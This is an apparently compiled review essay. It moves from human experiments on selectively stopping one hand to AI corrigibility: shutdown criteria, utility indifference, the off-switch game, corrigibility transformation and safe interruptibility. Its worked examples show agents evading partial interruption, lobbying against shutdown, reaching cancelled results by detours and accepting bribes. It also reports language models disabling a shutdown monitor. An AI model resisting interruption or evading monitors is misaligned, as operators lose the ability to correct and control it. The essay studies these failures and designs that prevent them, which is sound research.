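The analysis of each kind of stopping subtracted activity on ignore trials, to remove the effect of noticing a symbol. If people also suppressed their responses on ignore trials, the subtraction removed that suppression too. This may be why stimulus-selective stopping showed no significant activation of its own. But it can't explain the similarities or differences between the two kinds. If "slow go" and "fast go" stand for activity on trials with no symbol, the two calculations were

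response-selective activity = (stop one hand − slow go) − (ignore − fast go)

stimulus-selective activity = (stop both − slow go) − (ignore − fast go)

and subtracting the second from the first leaves

difference = stop one hand − stop both

The ignore trials cancel out, which leaves a comparison between trials where one hand pressed a key and trials where neither did. Some of the difference could therefore come from the movement itself.

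Van den Bosch partly allowed for this by looking for activity that appeared whether the left or the right hand had to stop. That removes activity specific to one hand, but not activity that accompanies a press with either hand. He attributes the premotor difference to reprogramming, which is plausible, but his data can't separate planning a new press from making it.

Weber and colleagues describe brain scans that give his explanation some independent support. The scans were taken during a stop-change task, in which people cancel one movement and replace it with another. Compared with stopping alone, changing produced extra activity only in regions where the second movement could explain it.

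Van den Bosch's discussion does not explain why the striatum differed between the two kinds of stopping. Striatal activity fell during stimulus-selective stopping but did not rise during response-selective stopping, and starting a movement can also involve the striatum. The difference might also be unreliable, because the Bayesian analysis counted even evidence classed as anecdotal. A more conventional analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons still found the premotor differences but no significant difference in the striatum.

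### How mixing the signals could hide a difference

Three of the four symbols told people to stop at least one hand, and people couldn't tell which symbol would come next, so it made sense to suppress both hands at first and then work out which, if either, to stop. Most people also stop at every signal in ordinary stimulus-selective tasks when stop signals are common. Van den Bosch may therefore have found one process because his task encouraged people to use the same strategy for both kinds of stopping.

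The stop-change task provides a precedent. According to Weber and colleagues, SSRTs have been longer in stop-change tasks than in simple stopping tasks when researchers ran the two separately. The difference disappeared when they mixed stopping and changing within a block. Mixing the tasks controls for attention and expectations, but it can remove differences that exist when people have time to prepare.

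Van den Bosch's participants did practise stimulus-selective and response-selective stopping in separate blocks before the scan. His published comparison covers only the mixed blocks.

The study is also small and unfinished. He had registered a plan to include 30 people and intended to reach that number before publishing the study as a research article. No peer-reviewed version or replication seems to have appeared in the ten years since. The results make a single process more likely for mixed signals, but they are not strong evidence that the two kinds of stopping are always one process.

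### What correlations between tasks can show

Another way to test whether the two kinds of selective stopping are one ability is to see whether people who do well in one also do well in the other. Van den Bosch compared averages and did not report this relationship. There seems to be no published correlation between stimulus-selective and two-handed response-selective stopping in the same people.

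Data for a related comparison may already exist. Science of Behavior Change (2017) gives the same data link for its stimulus-selective and motor-selective tasks, which suggests that the same people may have done both. After their scans, the participants in Bissett and colleagues' study completed about ten hours of online tasks that matched an earlier set of self-regulation tests. The researchers planned to release these results after checking them.

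However, this project's motor-selective task is the critical-response version, so even if it correlated highly with stimulus-selective stopping, we would learn little about stopping one hand while the other continues.

A low correlation would not be strong evidence of separate abilities either. Suppose scores on the two selective tasks correlate at 0.30, and the tasks have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The correction for unreliability gives

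true correlation = 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.55

Even if the abilities were identical, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55, so 0.30 is a little more than half of the expected maximum.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, or from about 0.20 to 0.86 after the same correction. With 23 people, as in van den Bosch's study, the corrected interval would include both no relation and a perfect one.

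Researchers also have to choose the right kind of reliability when correcting the correlation between the tasks, since stopping measures are much more consistent within a session than from one occasion to another. Suppose people do the two tasks a week apart and their scores correlate at 0.45. If each task has a reliability of 0.9 within a session but only 0.5 across a week, correcting with the within-session figure gives a correlation of 0.5, which would suggest two fairly distinct abilities. Correcting with the across-week figure gives 0.9, which would suggest nearly one. The across-week figure is appropriate here because week-to-week change also lowers the correlation between the tasks.

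Testing everyone on both tasks in one session avoids that problem, but people who slept badly may then do poorly on both, which would raise the correlation between the tasks even if the abilities were distinct.

A high correlation between the two selective tasks also needs to be compared with each task's correlations with other measures. If the two tasks correlate at 0.8 after correction, but each correlates just as strongly with simple stopping, people may have one general stopping ability and no separate ability to stop selectively. If both also correlate strongly with ordinary response speed, the common factor may be something other than stopping.

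### An experiment that could settle the question

Weber and colleagues call for experiments that compare stopping tasks in the same people while controlling for differences in the signals. Such an experiment on selective stopping could keep van den Bosch's characters, symbols and two-handed press but add separate blocks.

| Block | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|
| Simple | Two symbols, both meaning stop both hands |
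| Stimulus-selective | One means stop both hands, the other means ignore |
| Response-selective | One means stop the left hand, the other means stop the right |
| Mixed | Four symbols with van den Bosch's four meanings |
| No stopping | Two symbols, both to be ignored |

The two symbols in each separate block should be equally common and eye-catching, and their meanings should vary across participants. In both selective blocks, each hand then has to stop for half of the symbols, so people have similar reasons to hold back. If the two kinds differ in separate blocks but match in the mixed block, mixing changes how people stop. The no-stopping block would show how much of the reaction to an ignore signal comes from surprise alone.

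Researchers should measure stopping speed with electromyography (EMG), because the race model is unreliable in these tasks. Many stop trials and stiff buttons would give them enough cancelled muscle bursts to time. A few trials with no delay between the character and the symbol would help detect trigger failures.

Before collecting data, the researchers should decide the largest difference they would treat as equal, say 10 milliseconds. If response-selective stopping turned out slower, they could repeat the test but tell participants in advance which hand they might have to stop. If the difference then disappeared, it probably came from choosing the hand, and the suppression itself could still be the same.

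The strongest evidence would come from interfering with brain activity. Weber and colleagues name two sites where stimulation can slow stopping, the pre-supplementary motor area and the inferior frontal gyrus. Researchers could stimulate each site in a separate session, add a sham session for comparison, and check whether stimulating either site affects only one kind of selective stopping.

A brain-scan study would need another control, such as trials in which an extra symbol means stop both hands and press a foot pedal. If premotor activity were as high on these trials as when people stop one hand, the difference van den Bosch reported would probably reflect the new movement. If it stayed low, his explanation would be less convincing.

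In a study of individual differences, each participant should do all the tasks twice, on separate days, so that the researchers can measure reliability over the same period as the correlation. The sample size needed depends heavily on that reliability. Suppose the question is whether the true correlation is 1 or 0.7. With a reliability of 0.8 in both tasks, the observed correlation would be 0.8 or 0.56, and about 40 people would give an 80% chance of telling them apart. With a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.5 or 0.35, and the study would need about 235 people for the same chance.

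Much of this needs no new equipment. Wadsley and colleagues have published an open-source toolbox for selective stopping that includes the two-handed task. Recording muscle activity in 40 people over two sessions is also realistic. The brain stimulation would be harder, because its effects vary from person to person and a null result could just mean that the stimulation was too weak.

No one has run such an experiment yet. Some of the existing evidence on people compares only one kind of selective stopping with complete stopping.

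| Meaning of "one capability" | Source | Finding | Supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | van den Bosch | No difference in two right-sided regions linked to stopping, but differences in premotor areas and the striatum | One mechanism, tentatively | Only one-handed stops included a key press |
| Same mechanism | Weber and colleagues | Stop and ignore signals suppress the motor system similarly for about 200 ms | A shared early stage | Surprise may cause part of it |
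| Same speed | van den Bosch | Failed stops took 566 and 562 ms on average in the two selective kinds | Similar speed | No valid SSRTs, and mixed signals |
| Same speed | Weber and colleagues | EMG shows that people stop one hand as fast as both | Same speed for response-selective and complete stopping | Does not test stimulus-selective stopping |
| Same speed | *When holding your horses meets the deer in the headlights* | SSRT of 276 ms for response-selective stopping and 254 ms for complete stopping | Different speeds | The race model does not cover the continuing hand |
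| Linked individual differences | None found for the two selective kinds | No published correlation | Neither view | Existing data mostly use the critical-response task |

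## Whether an agent that accepts full shutdown also accepts partial interruption

Designers can use the experiments on people to list five things to check separately: noticing the signal, judging whether it calls for a stop, choosing which action to stop, suppressing that action, and carrying on with the rest. An AI agent has to do something similar when an operator cancels one step of its plan, and it could fail at any one of these while doing the other four well.

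The experiments can't show how an artificial agent will perform on any item on the list. The broad brake and the stopping delay depend on nerves and muscles, which software doesn't have. A designer might reasonably ask whether an agent launches several steps with a single command, as people seem to do with a two-handed press, but can find out only from the agent's own code and logs.

The list also omits the incentive to avoid being interrupted. The participants had agreed to stop when asked and had little reason to avoid the signal, but an agent may lose something when an operator cancels a step, which gives it a reason to prevent the cancellation. Formal work on corrigibility studies this incentive mainly for full shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and advises developers to let operators redirect an agent partway through a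 job without ending it, and to provide graded responses from slowing the agent down to terminating it.

### Five criteria for shutdown

Soares and colleagues study a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. The programmers have one function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and they want to combine the two so that the agent meets five criteria. The right-hand column below adapts each criterion to partial stops.

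| Criterion for full shutdown | Counterpart for a partial stop |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Drop the cancelled step, and do not reach its result another way |
| Have no incentive to prevent the press | Have no incentive to prevent the cancellation of any step |
| Have no incentive to cause the press | Have no incentive to get a step cancelled |
| Build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | Build other agents only if they also obey cancellations |
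| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Pursue the remaining steps, even after the stop |

The last row differs most because an agent has nothing left to do after a full shutdown, so the original criteria don't need a rule about continuing the remaining work. An agent could meet all five criteria and still abandon the whole job at every partial stop.

Researchers disagree about the third criterion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. The case for dropping it is stronger with partial stops. If the agent moving the customer database notices that nobody has checked the new copy, the operator would want it to suggest cancelling the deletion. For partial stops, a criterion only needs to rule out misleading the operator or causing trouble to get a step cancelled.

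### Paying the agent for what it loses

Soares and colleagues prove that the reward for shutting down can be too low or too high. Suppose an agent's plan is worth 16 to it, there is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the agent can give up 1 unit of value to prevent the press. If shutdown is worth nothing, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 and blocking it is worth 15, so the agent blocks it. If shutdown is worth 30, the agent gains more from being shut down than from working, and it might misbehave on purpose to get the programmers to press the button. If shutdown is worth 16, the agent has no reason to block the button or to provoke someone into pressing it.

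Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an agent indifferent in this way. His example was an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator, where the danger is that the AI takes control of the detonator or of the person. In utility indifference, the agent receives

compensation = value it expects if it continues − value it expects after the stop

which brings its total to the same amount whether or not the stop happens. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also asks that the agent want to keep the switch working. The compensation alone doesn't provide that, since an agent that gains nothing from a switch has no reason to maintain it.

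### An agent that accepts shutdown and evades a partial stop

Suppose the plan worth 16 consists of two steps, worth 10 and 6. The designers have compensated the agent for full shutdown but did not think about partial stops. There is a 30% chance that an operator will cancel the second step, and the agent can spend 1 to make this impossible, perhaps by rushing the step through early. (The numbers in this and the following two-step examples are illustrations, and the calculations do not come from published work.)

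complying = 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 14.2

evading = 10 + 6 − 1 = 15

The agent evades the partial interruption. The chance of a full shutdown doesn't change this, because the agent is compensated for whatever it would lose in a shutdown. The same agent would leave the shutdown button alone and shut down on command, so a guarantee that an agent accepts full shutdown does not imply that it accepts partial interruption.

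Accepting partial interruption does not imply accepting full shutdown either. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a possible override as a constant source of expected loss for any agent that regards its goal as settled, and argues that whether the agent evades the override depends on how that loss compares with the loss from evading it. Suppose the designers offer no compensation and each kind of stop has a 30% chance of happening. The expected loss is 4.8 from a full shutdown and 1.8 from a partial stop. If evading either one means a loss of 3, the agent will accept the partial stop and evade the shutdown.

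Giving the agent a reward of 6 whenever an operator cancels the second step makes complying worth 16 and evading 15, so the agent complies. But a fixed reward for each cancelled step works only if the total value is the sum of the steps' values.

Suppose two steps are worth 10 to an agent only if both are completed, like copying a database and redirecting customers to the copy. Cancelling either step alone loses 10, so the agent gets a compensating reward of 10 for each cancelled step. If an operator cancels both, the agent receives 20 for a loss of 10, which gives it a reason to get both cancelled. Now suppose either step alone would achieve the whole 10, as when an agent makes two backups and needs one. Cancelling just one loses nothing, so the agent gets no compensating reward for either step. If an operator cancels both, the agent loses 10 and receives nothing, which gives it a reason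 to resist.

Designers can avoid both errors by calculating each payment when the cancellation happens, based on what the operator has already cancelled, so that the total matches the loss in both cases. In the first case, the first cancellation pays 10 and the second pays nothing, because the remaining step was already worthless. In the second case, the first pays nothing and the second pays 10.

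Compensating the agent still doesn't prevent substitution. Suppose an operator cancels the step worth 6, and the agent can reach the same result by a detour that lowers its total by 1. If the compensation is 6, the agent can receive it, take the detour and finish with 21, so it has a reason to get the step cancelled. If the compensation accounts for the detour, it is only 1, and the agent is indifferent to the cancellation but still takes the detour. The compensation is fixed by the time the agent chooses what to do next, so it can't affect that choice. To prevent the detour, the utility function that applies after the stop must assign no value to the result, however the agent reaches it.

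### A factory that has to stop making petrol cars

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) applied this kind of compensation to a partial stop. In his simulation, an agent runs a factory that makes ten cars per time step. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. People eventually press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", after which a petrol car is worth −2. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press.

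Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the button whenever it had any power to. Holtman then added a compensating reward, given when someone presses the button, equal to what the agent would have received without the press minus what it can still receive afterwards. If ten time steps remain, for instance, the agent would receive 200 for making petrol cars and 100 for making electric cars (ignoring the discount on later rewards), so the compensation is 100. The compensated agent didn't lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power tested. It made petrol cars until the press and electric cars from then on. Utility indifference can therefore cover a partial stop if the designers specify the reward for the remaining work in advance.

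The agent's remaining work was less reliable than its stopping, however. In another simulation, something was going to disable electric production later, and the agent could prevent this early by giving up one car. The compensated agent didn't, because before the press it chose its actions much as if nobody would ever press the button. After the press, it made electric cars for three steps and then made nothing. Its failure to prepare caused a form of spillover.

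To remedy this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the value the agent could achieve after the stop falls below a threshold of 5. The agent then protects electric production. But 5 is half of what electric cars bring in during one time step, so the penalty guarantees only that minimum. A designer could raise the threshold, but would have to decide beforehand how much of the remaining work to protect.

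The same penalty gives the agent a reason to build a stop function into a second petrol-car line, but not into a line that makes only petrol engines. The reward after the press counts finished cars, so unwanted engines don't reduce it, and the agent has no incentive to make sure that the sub-agent running the engine line can stop. As a result, only the last stage of petrol production ends, although the operator wanted all of it to end.

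Holtman replies that an agent unsure of its future tasks will usually prefer sub-agents it can stop and redirect. He adds that society could make stoppable components cheaper than unstoppable ones, and that designers could penalise the existence of unstoppable sub-agents, though they would then have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" without loopholes. His proof relies on the first reply, so its guarantee about sub-agents is partly an assumption. That assumption is plausible for an agent with varied work, but weaker for one that expects to need petrol engines indefinitely.

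Casper (2020) objects in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that the method isn't robust where something can alter the agent's utility function. Holtman's own simulations support this. When an outsider offered free petrol cars in exchange for removing the compensation, the agent refused four cars and accepted six. A large penalty for changing its reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000, but also made the agent easier to blackmail with threats to change that function.

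The formula's minus sign is another weakness. According to LessWrong's page *utility indifference*, an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein led people to regard one version of the method as flawed, and the page warns against ever subtracting a utility function. In a partial stop, the designers subtract the value of the work that should continue. If the factory agent could make electric production look worth only 60 at the moment of the press, it would receive 140, then earn the usual 100, and finish with 240 instead of 200. Holtman's simulated agent predicts the future perfectly, so this problem doesn't arise in his results.

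### Deferring because the human may know better

An agent might also accept interruption because it wants what its operator wants and is unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. If the action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0, a rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. The robot therefore never loses by proposing the action first, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

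Their proof gives the size of the gain. It is the smaller of two amounts, the average benefit that good actions contribute and the average harm that bad ones contribute. For a step that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, both amounts are 5. Two independent steps of this kind show how much the form of the veto matters:

| Values of the two steps | No veto | One veto on the whole plan | Stop everything at any point | Veto on each step |
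|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10, +10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| +10, −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −10, +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| −10, −10 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

A veto on each step is worth 10 and a veto on the whole plan is worth 5, because only the veto on each step lets the person remove a bad step and keep a good one. Such an agent would have more reason to accept partial interruption than full shutdown.

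This reason to defer depends on the agent being uncertain and the person deciding well. If the agent is certain what an action is worth, asking gains nothing, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes asking worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, for example, that an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

If the agent is less confident, it defers only to a person who is accurate enough. Suppose the agent thinks each step has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 8 per step. If the person judges correctly with probability r, asking is worth 10r − 1, so the agent defers only if the person is right at least 90% of the time. For a single veto on both steps together, the required accuracy is nearly 99%. The agent would therefore let a person who is right 95% of the time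 in both cases veto individual steps but not the whole plan. In the paper's model of human error, however, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The two requirements then coincide in this example, because a person who is 90% accurate about a step is also accurate enough about the plan.

The result can also reverse if the person judges each step in isolation. Suppose the first step, such as taking a service offline, does 5 units of harm but makes possible a second step with 15 units of benefit. A person who looks only at the first step would veto it and lose the net benefit of 10, even though they would approve the whole plan if asked about it. An agent that foresees this has a reason to bypass the veto on individual steps but not the veto on the whole plan.

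*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent learning what people value may disobey a shutdown command if its model of their possible values is wrong. The same applies when an operator cancels a single step. If the model leaves out the possibility that anyone would want to keep old data, the agent will learn little from the operator's request to keep it.

### Accepting a new goal, and accepting it in time

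In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of change to an agent's goal. A partial stop is then easy to describe as another change, in which the operator's message replaces the goal "move the database and delete the old copy" with "move the database and keep the old copy".

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the prospect of such an update never changes which actions are best for the agent. A corrigible goal is also interruptible if this holds even when the update could cut off an action partway. The difference matters for long actions. If the deletion runs for an hour as a single action, an agent with a corrigible goal might accept the new goal only when the hour is over.

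The transformation in the title can make nearly any goal meet both definitions. First, the designers let the agent refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to give up anything to prevent an update from arriving. They then reward each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates, and add a small bonus for accepting them. In the two-step example, carrying on while accepting updates earns 16 plus the bonus, and evading the partial stop earns 15 plus the bonus, so the agent carries on and accepts the cancellation.

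This is a stronger result for partial stops than utility indifference gives, because nobody has to calculate the agent's loss from each cancellation. But the agent must accept or reject all updates together. Hudson mentions that the agent could instead specify which updates to accept. If the designers then attached the bonus only to shutdown, the agent would have no reason to accept a partial stop, though it would also have no reason to use resources to avoid one. The designers also have to designate a channel for cancelling steps, since the guarantee covers only updates that arrive through designated channels.

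The agent's behavior after the update depends on its new goal. If that goal rewards freeing disk space, the agent may release the old disks. If nobody has applied the transformation to the new goal, the agent may resist the next cancellation. Interruptibility also doesn't determine what an override leaves running. If a single action both redirects the customers and deletes the old data, interrupting it stops both.

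Hudson also proves that if an agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only "non-consequentialist" goals can be interruptible. Under such a goal, the reward depends on which action the agent chooses in a given situation, not on the action's later results. If the reward did depend on those results, the chance of an interruption would change the results the agent expects, and could therefore change which action was best. The agent still plans ahead, because the reward includes a prediction of each action's consequences. How good its plans are, and how well the guarantee holds in practice, therefore depend on that prediction.

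One of Hudson's experiments comes close to testing a partial stop. In a small grid world, an agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it was updated to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The transformed agent stayed closer to the intended behaviour than the alternatives, although large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well. Because the update supplied a ready-made policy for the remaining work, the experiment tested whether the agent accepted the change, not whether it could work out how to continue.

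In one experiment, three language models had to pass coding tests while a monitor threatened to shut them down for cheating. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told to pass the tests and that they could disable it, but 1% of the time when given a transformed version of the same goal. The threat was always a full shutdown, so these figures don't show how the models would respond to the interruption of a single step.

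### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five scores instead of one. In order of priority, they are for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that it loses more by acting without approval than it could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task combined. In the two-step example, evading the partial stop gains 0.8 on the task, which couldn't outweigh the loss on deference.

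In the version with many steps, the agent proposes an action at each round and the human answers "on" or "off". Answering "off" shuts the agent down permanently, so a human who objects only to the deletion has to end the whole job. This arrangement is worth 7.5 in the table above. It is worse than a true step-by-step veto when the first step is bad and the second is good, because the human can't skip the first and keep the second.

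A designer could add a third answer, "skip this action and continue". The agent would probably still ask first, since the deference score rewards asking regardless of the answer. It might then propose another route to the same result, but having to ask about that too offers some protection against substitution. The truthfulness score offers limited protection, because the agent could truthfully propose to release the old disks without mentioning that this would destroy the data. Nayebi's theorems would also need new proofs, because they assume that a refusal ends everything.

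The theorem for many steps is weaker than it first appears. It uses a discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later, and requires each of three safety margins to be larger than

2 × (sum of the weighted scores at their maximum) × γ / (1 − γ)

The margin for side effects is always smaller than the weight on that score. The three scores ranked above it have larger weights, so the sum in the formula is more than four times that weight. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ / (1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that values a result one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one would be of little use for moving a database.

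If an agent's scores are imperfectly learned, the theorem limits the chance of a violation to the size of its errors multiplied by several factors. With γ below 1/9, one of these factors exceeds 7,000 for a five-step plan. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a more patient agent might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, even for full shutdown.

Ranked designs also depend on the infrastructure around the agent. Perez notes that a related proposal by Benavoli works only if that infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state. Cleaning up after a stop is at least as hard when some of the steps continue.

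### Refusing to compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that, as Hudson describes it, compares only histories of the same length. It has no preference between a run that ends early and one that goes on, so it won't give anything up to avoid being shut down.

If an agent considers the two runs equally good, a small improvement to the longer run will make the agent prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences still has no preference after the improvement. Clark says his argument about overrides doesn't cover such an agent, because the argument assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes.

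The feature that makes the agent accept full shutdown gives it no reason to accept a partial stop, which usually leaves the length of the run unchanged. When the agent moves the database, the run has the same number of steps whether it then deletes the old data or leaves them alone. The agent can therefore compare the two histories, and it prefers the one in which it gets everything done. In the two-step example, it compares 14.2 with 15 and evades the partial stop, as an ordinary agent would.

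One could extend the idea by having the agent compare histories only if the operator has cancelled the same steps in both. It would then have no preference between finishing the plan and losing the second step. Among histories with no cancellations, carrying on is worth 16 and evading 15, so it would carry on. The agent could check whether two histories have the same cancelled steps without listing every possible set, of which a ten-step plan has 1,024.

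The extension does not address substitution. A history in which the old data survive and one in which other data overwrite them both count as "deletion cancelled", so the agent compares them and may prefer the second. Hudson's criticism of the original, that the agent treats a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain, would probably apply to the extension too. After receiving a cancellation, an agent might therefore keep preparing for the unlikely case in which the step went ahead anyway.

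*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) raises a more general objection to incomplete preferences. It proves that a broad class of them can't satisfy two principles about gambles at once. One is that a part common to two gambles shouldn't affect which is better. The other is that a gamble can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some outcome of the alternative. This is a serious problem for the claim that such preferences are rational, but a less serious one for an engineer, who could build an agent that violates one of the principles. The engineer would still need to check that the violation doesn't lead to bad choices and that further training doesn't remove it.

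### Enforcing a partial stop from outside

Designers could also rely less on the agent's incentives. Perez concludes from the theoretical results that regulators should look to permissions and external controls that work without the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends stopping mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning. For example, the operator could withdraw the database agent's permission to delete and leave its other permissions in place.

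Such a control can block the command no matter what the agent would gain by running it. But it can't make the agent finish the copy or redirect the customers, and it blocks only the routes someone has thought of, which may not include releasing the old disks. Soares and colleagues similarly argue that penalties for bad behaviour leave the agent with a reason to search for loopholes in the designers' definition of it.

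## How learning agents respond when single actions are overridden

An operator can block an action from outside without the agent's cooperation, but an agent that is still learning may change its behaviour afterwards. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to earn more reward. If an operator repeatedly intervenes at one point in a job and the agent earns less reward there as a result, the agent can learn to avoid that point, along with parts of the job that nobody objected to.

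*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important task of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Going out therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. It still shuts down when told to, without resisting, but it also leaves the boxes outside on dry days, a form of spillover that builds up during training.

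### A scheme for overriding single actions

Orseau and Armstrong's scheme has three parts. An initiation function, I, gives a number from 0 to 1 for each situation, depending on whether the agent should be interrupted there. A second number, θ, limits how often the interruption takes effect. An interruption policy chooses the agent's actions while the interruption lasts. The probability of an action is then

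θ × I × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its probability under the agent's own policy)

This makes the scheme selective by design. For the database agent, I could be 1 only when the agent is about to delete the old data, and the interruption policy could be to leave the data alone. The agent would follow its own policy at every other step. Full shutdown is the special case in which I is always 1 and the interruption policy is to do nothing.

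All three parts belong to the agent, not its environment. θ is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the overrides, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Utility indifference compensates an agent for the utility it loses when interrupted, whereas safe interruptibility is meant to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns.

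### Two learning rules and two routes

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Route L gives a reward of 6. Route R leads to a junction where continuing gives a reward of 10, but half the time an operator makes the agent exit there with a reward of 0.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning rules, keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. With enough experience, both learn that continuing from the junction is worth 10 and exiting is worth 0. They differ in how they update the estimate for the earlier choice of R. Q-learning moves it towards the value of the best action at the junction, while Sarsa moves it towards the value of the action the agent actually took there.

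Suppose the current estimate for R is 8 and each trip closes a tenth of the gap:

| | Trip that goes on | Trip with a forced exit | Long-run estimate for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 8 → 8.2 | 8 → 8.2 | 10 |
| Sarsa | 8 → 8.2 | 8 → 7.2 | 5 |

The Q-learning agent keeps taking R. The Sarsa agent ends up preferring L, which pays 6.

Sarsa's estimate is accurate as long as the operator keeps stepping in, since a trip along R then earns 5 on average. Q-learning's estimate is accurate for a world without overrides, and an agent that relies on it while overrides continue earns 1 less per trip than it could. If the share of forced exits is p, Sarsa's estimate for R is 10 × (1 − p), so the agent switches to L once p passes 40%. After that the operator would see hardly any need to intervene, and could easily mistake this for better behaviour.

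Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also present Safe Sarsa, a small change to Sarsa that makes it safely interruptible. Its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. At the junction, that policy almost always continues, so the estimate for R approaches 10 as the agent explores less.

### Why the agent must sometimes disobey

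An agent can learn that continuing gives a reward of 10 only if it is sometimes allowed to continue. If the operator forced an exit every time, the agent's estimate for continuing would stay at its initial value. The proof therefore requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, however long it learns. To allow this, θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it.

In one schedule that works, an agent that has visited a state n times explores at random with probability c/√n and ignores an override with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. With m actions, the chance of trying any particular one is at least cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent keeps trying every action.

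If c′ is 1 and an override is attempted on every visit, the agent ignores about 200 of the first 10,000 overrides and is still ignoring 1% of them by the end of that run. A smaller c′ reduces these numbers but slows learning. Ignoring some overrides might be tolerable for a robot in the rain, but not for an agent that is about to delete customer records.

Irreversible steps also violate the proof's assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. An engineer could satisfy both conditions by training the agent on disposable copies of the database and enforcing every override in live use. Orseau and Armstrong point out that learning first and adding interruptions later avoids the problem, which arises when agents keep learning while people interrupt them.

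### Interrupting one agent changes what another learns

An agent can learn from interruptions to other agents, even if nobody interrupts it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars on a narrow road, both rewarded for speed and penalised for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, since that keeps both cars moving fast. Adam can still brake at any time but is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

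Using Q-learning in each car separately would not prevent this. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each receives a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Both have settled on choosing 0. An operator then forces the second agent to choose 1 in 60% of rounds. The first agent's average reward is now 0.4 for choosing 0 and 0.6 for choosing 1, so it switches to 1. The first agent's learning rule ignores overrides of its own actions, but overrides of the other agent affect its rewards as a change in the environment would. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a version of this game, with overrides of both agents, to prove that independent Q-learners fail.

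They had to change the definition of safe interruptibility first, because the best policy for one agent in a group depends on what the others do. Their version requires that agents keep trying everything, and that the way an agent's estimates change after a given state and action doesn't depend on how often people interrupt. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet it. Such an agent would store a separate value for each pair of choices, and a pair of zeros always pays 1 however rarely it occurs. (If it then chooses by predicting what the others will do, though, interruptions can affect its behaviour through the prediction.)

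For agents that see only their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signaling to every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then discard the interrupted steps. In the number game, this leaves only the rounds in which the second agent chose freely, so 0 again yields a reward of 1.

Discarding interrupted steps loses most of the data in large groups. If people interrupt each of 10 agents independently in 10% of steps, only 35% of steps remain with no interruptions. With 50 agents, about 0.5% do. Exploration schedules must also slow down as groups grow. The worst-case schedule lets each of 10 agents ignore up to 40% of overrides on the 10,000th visit to a state, although El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice.

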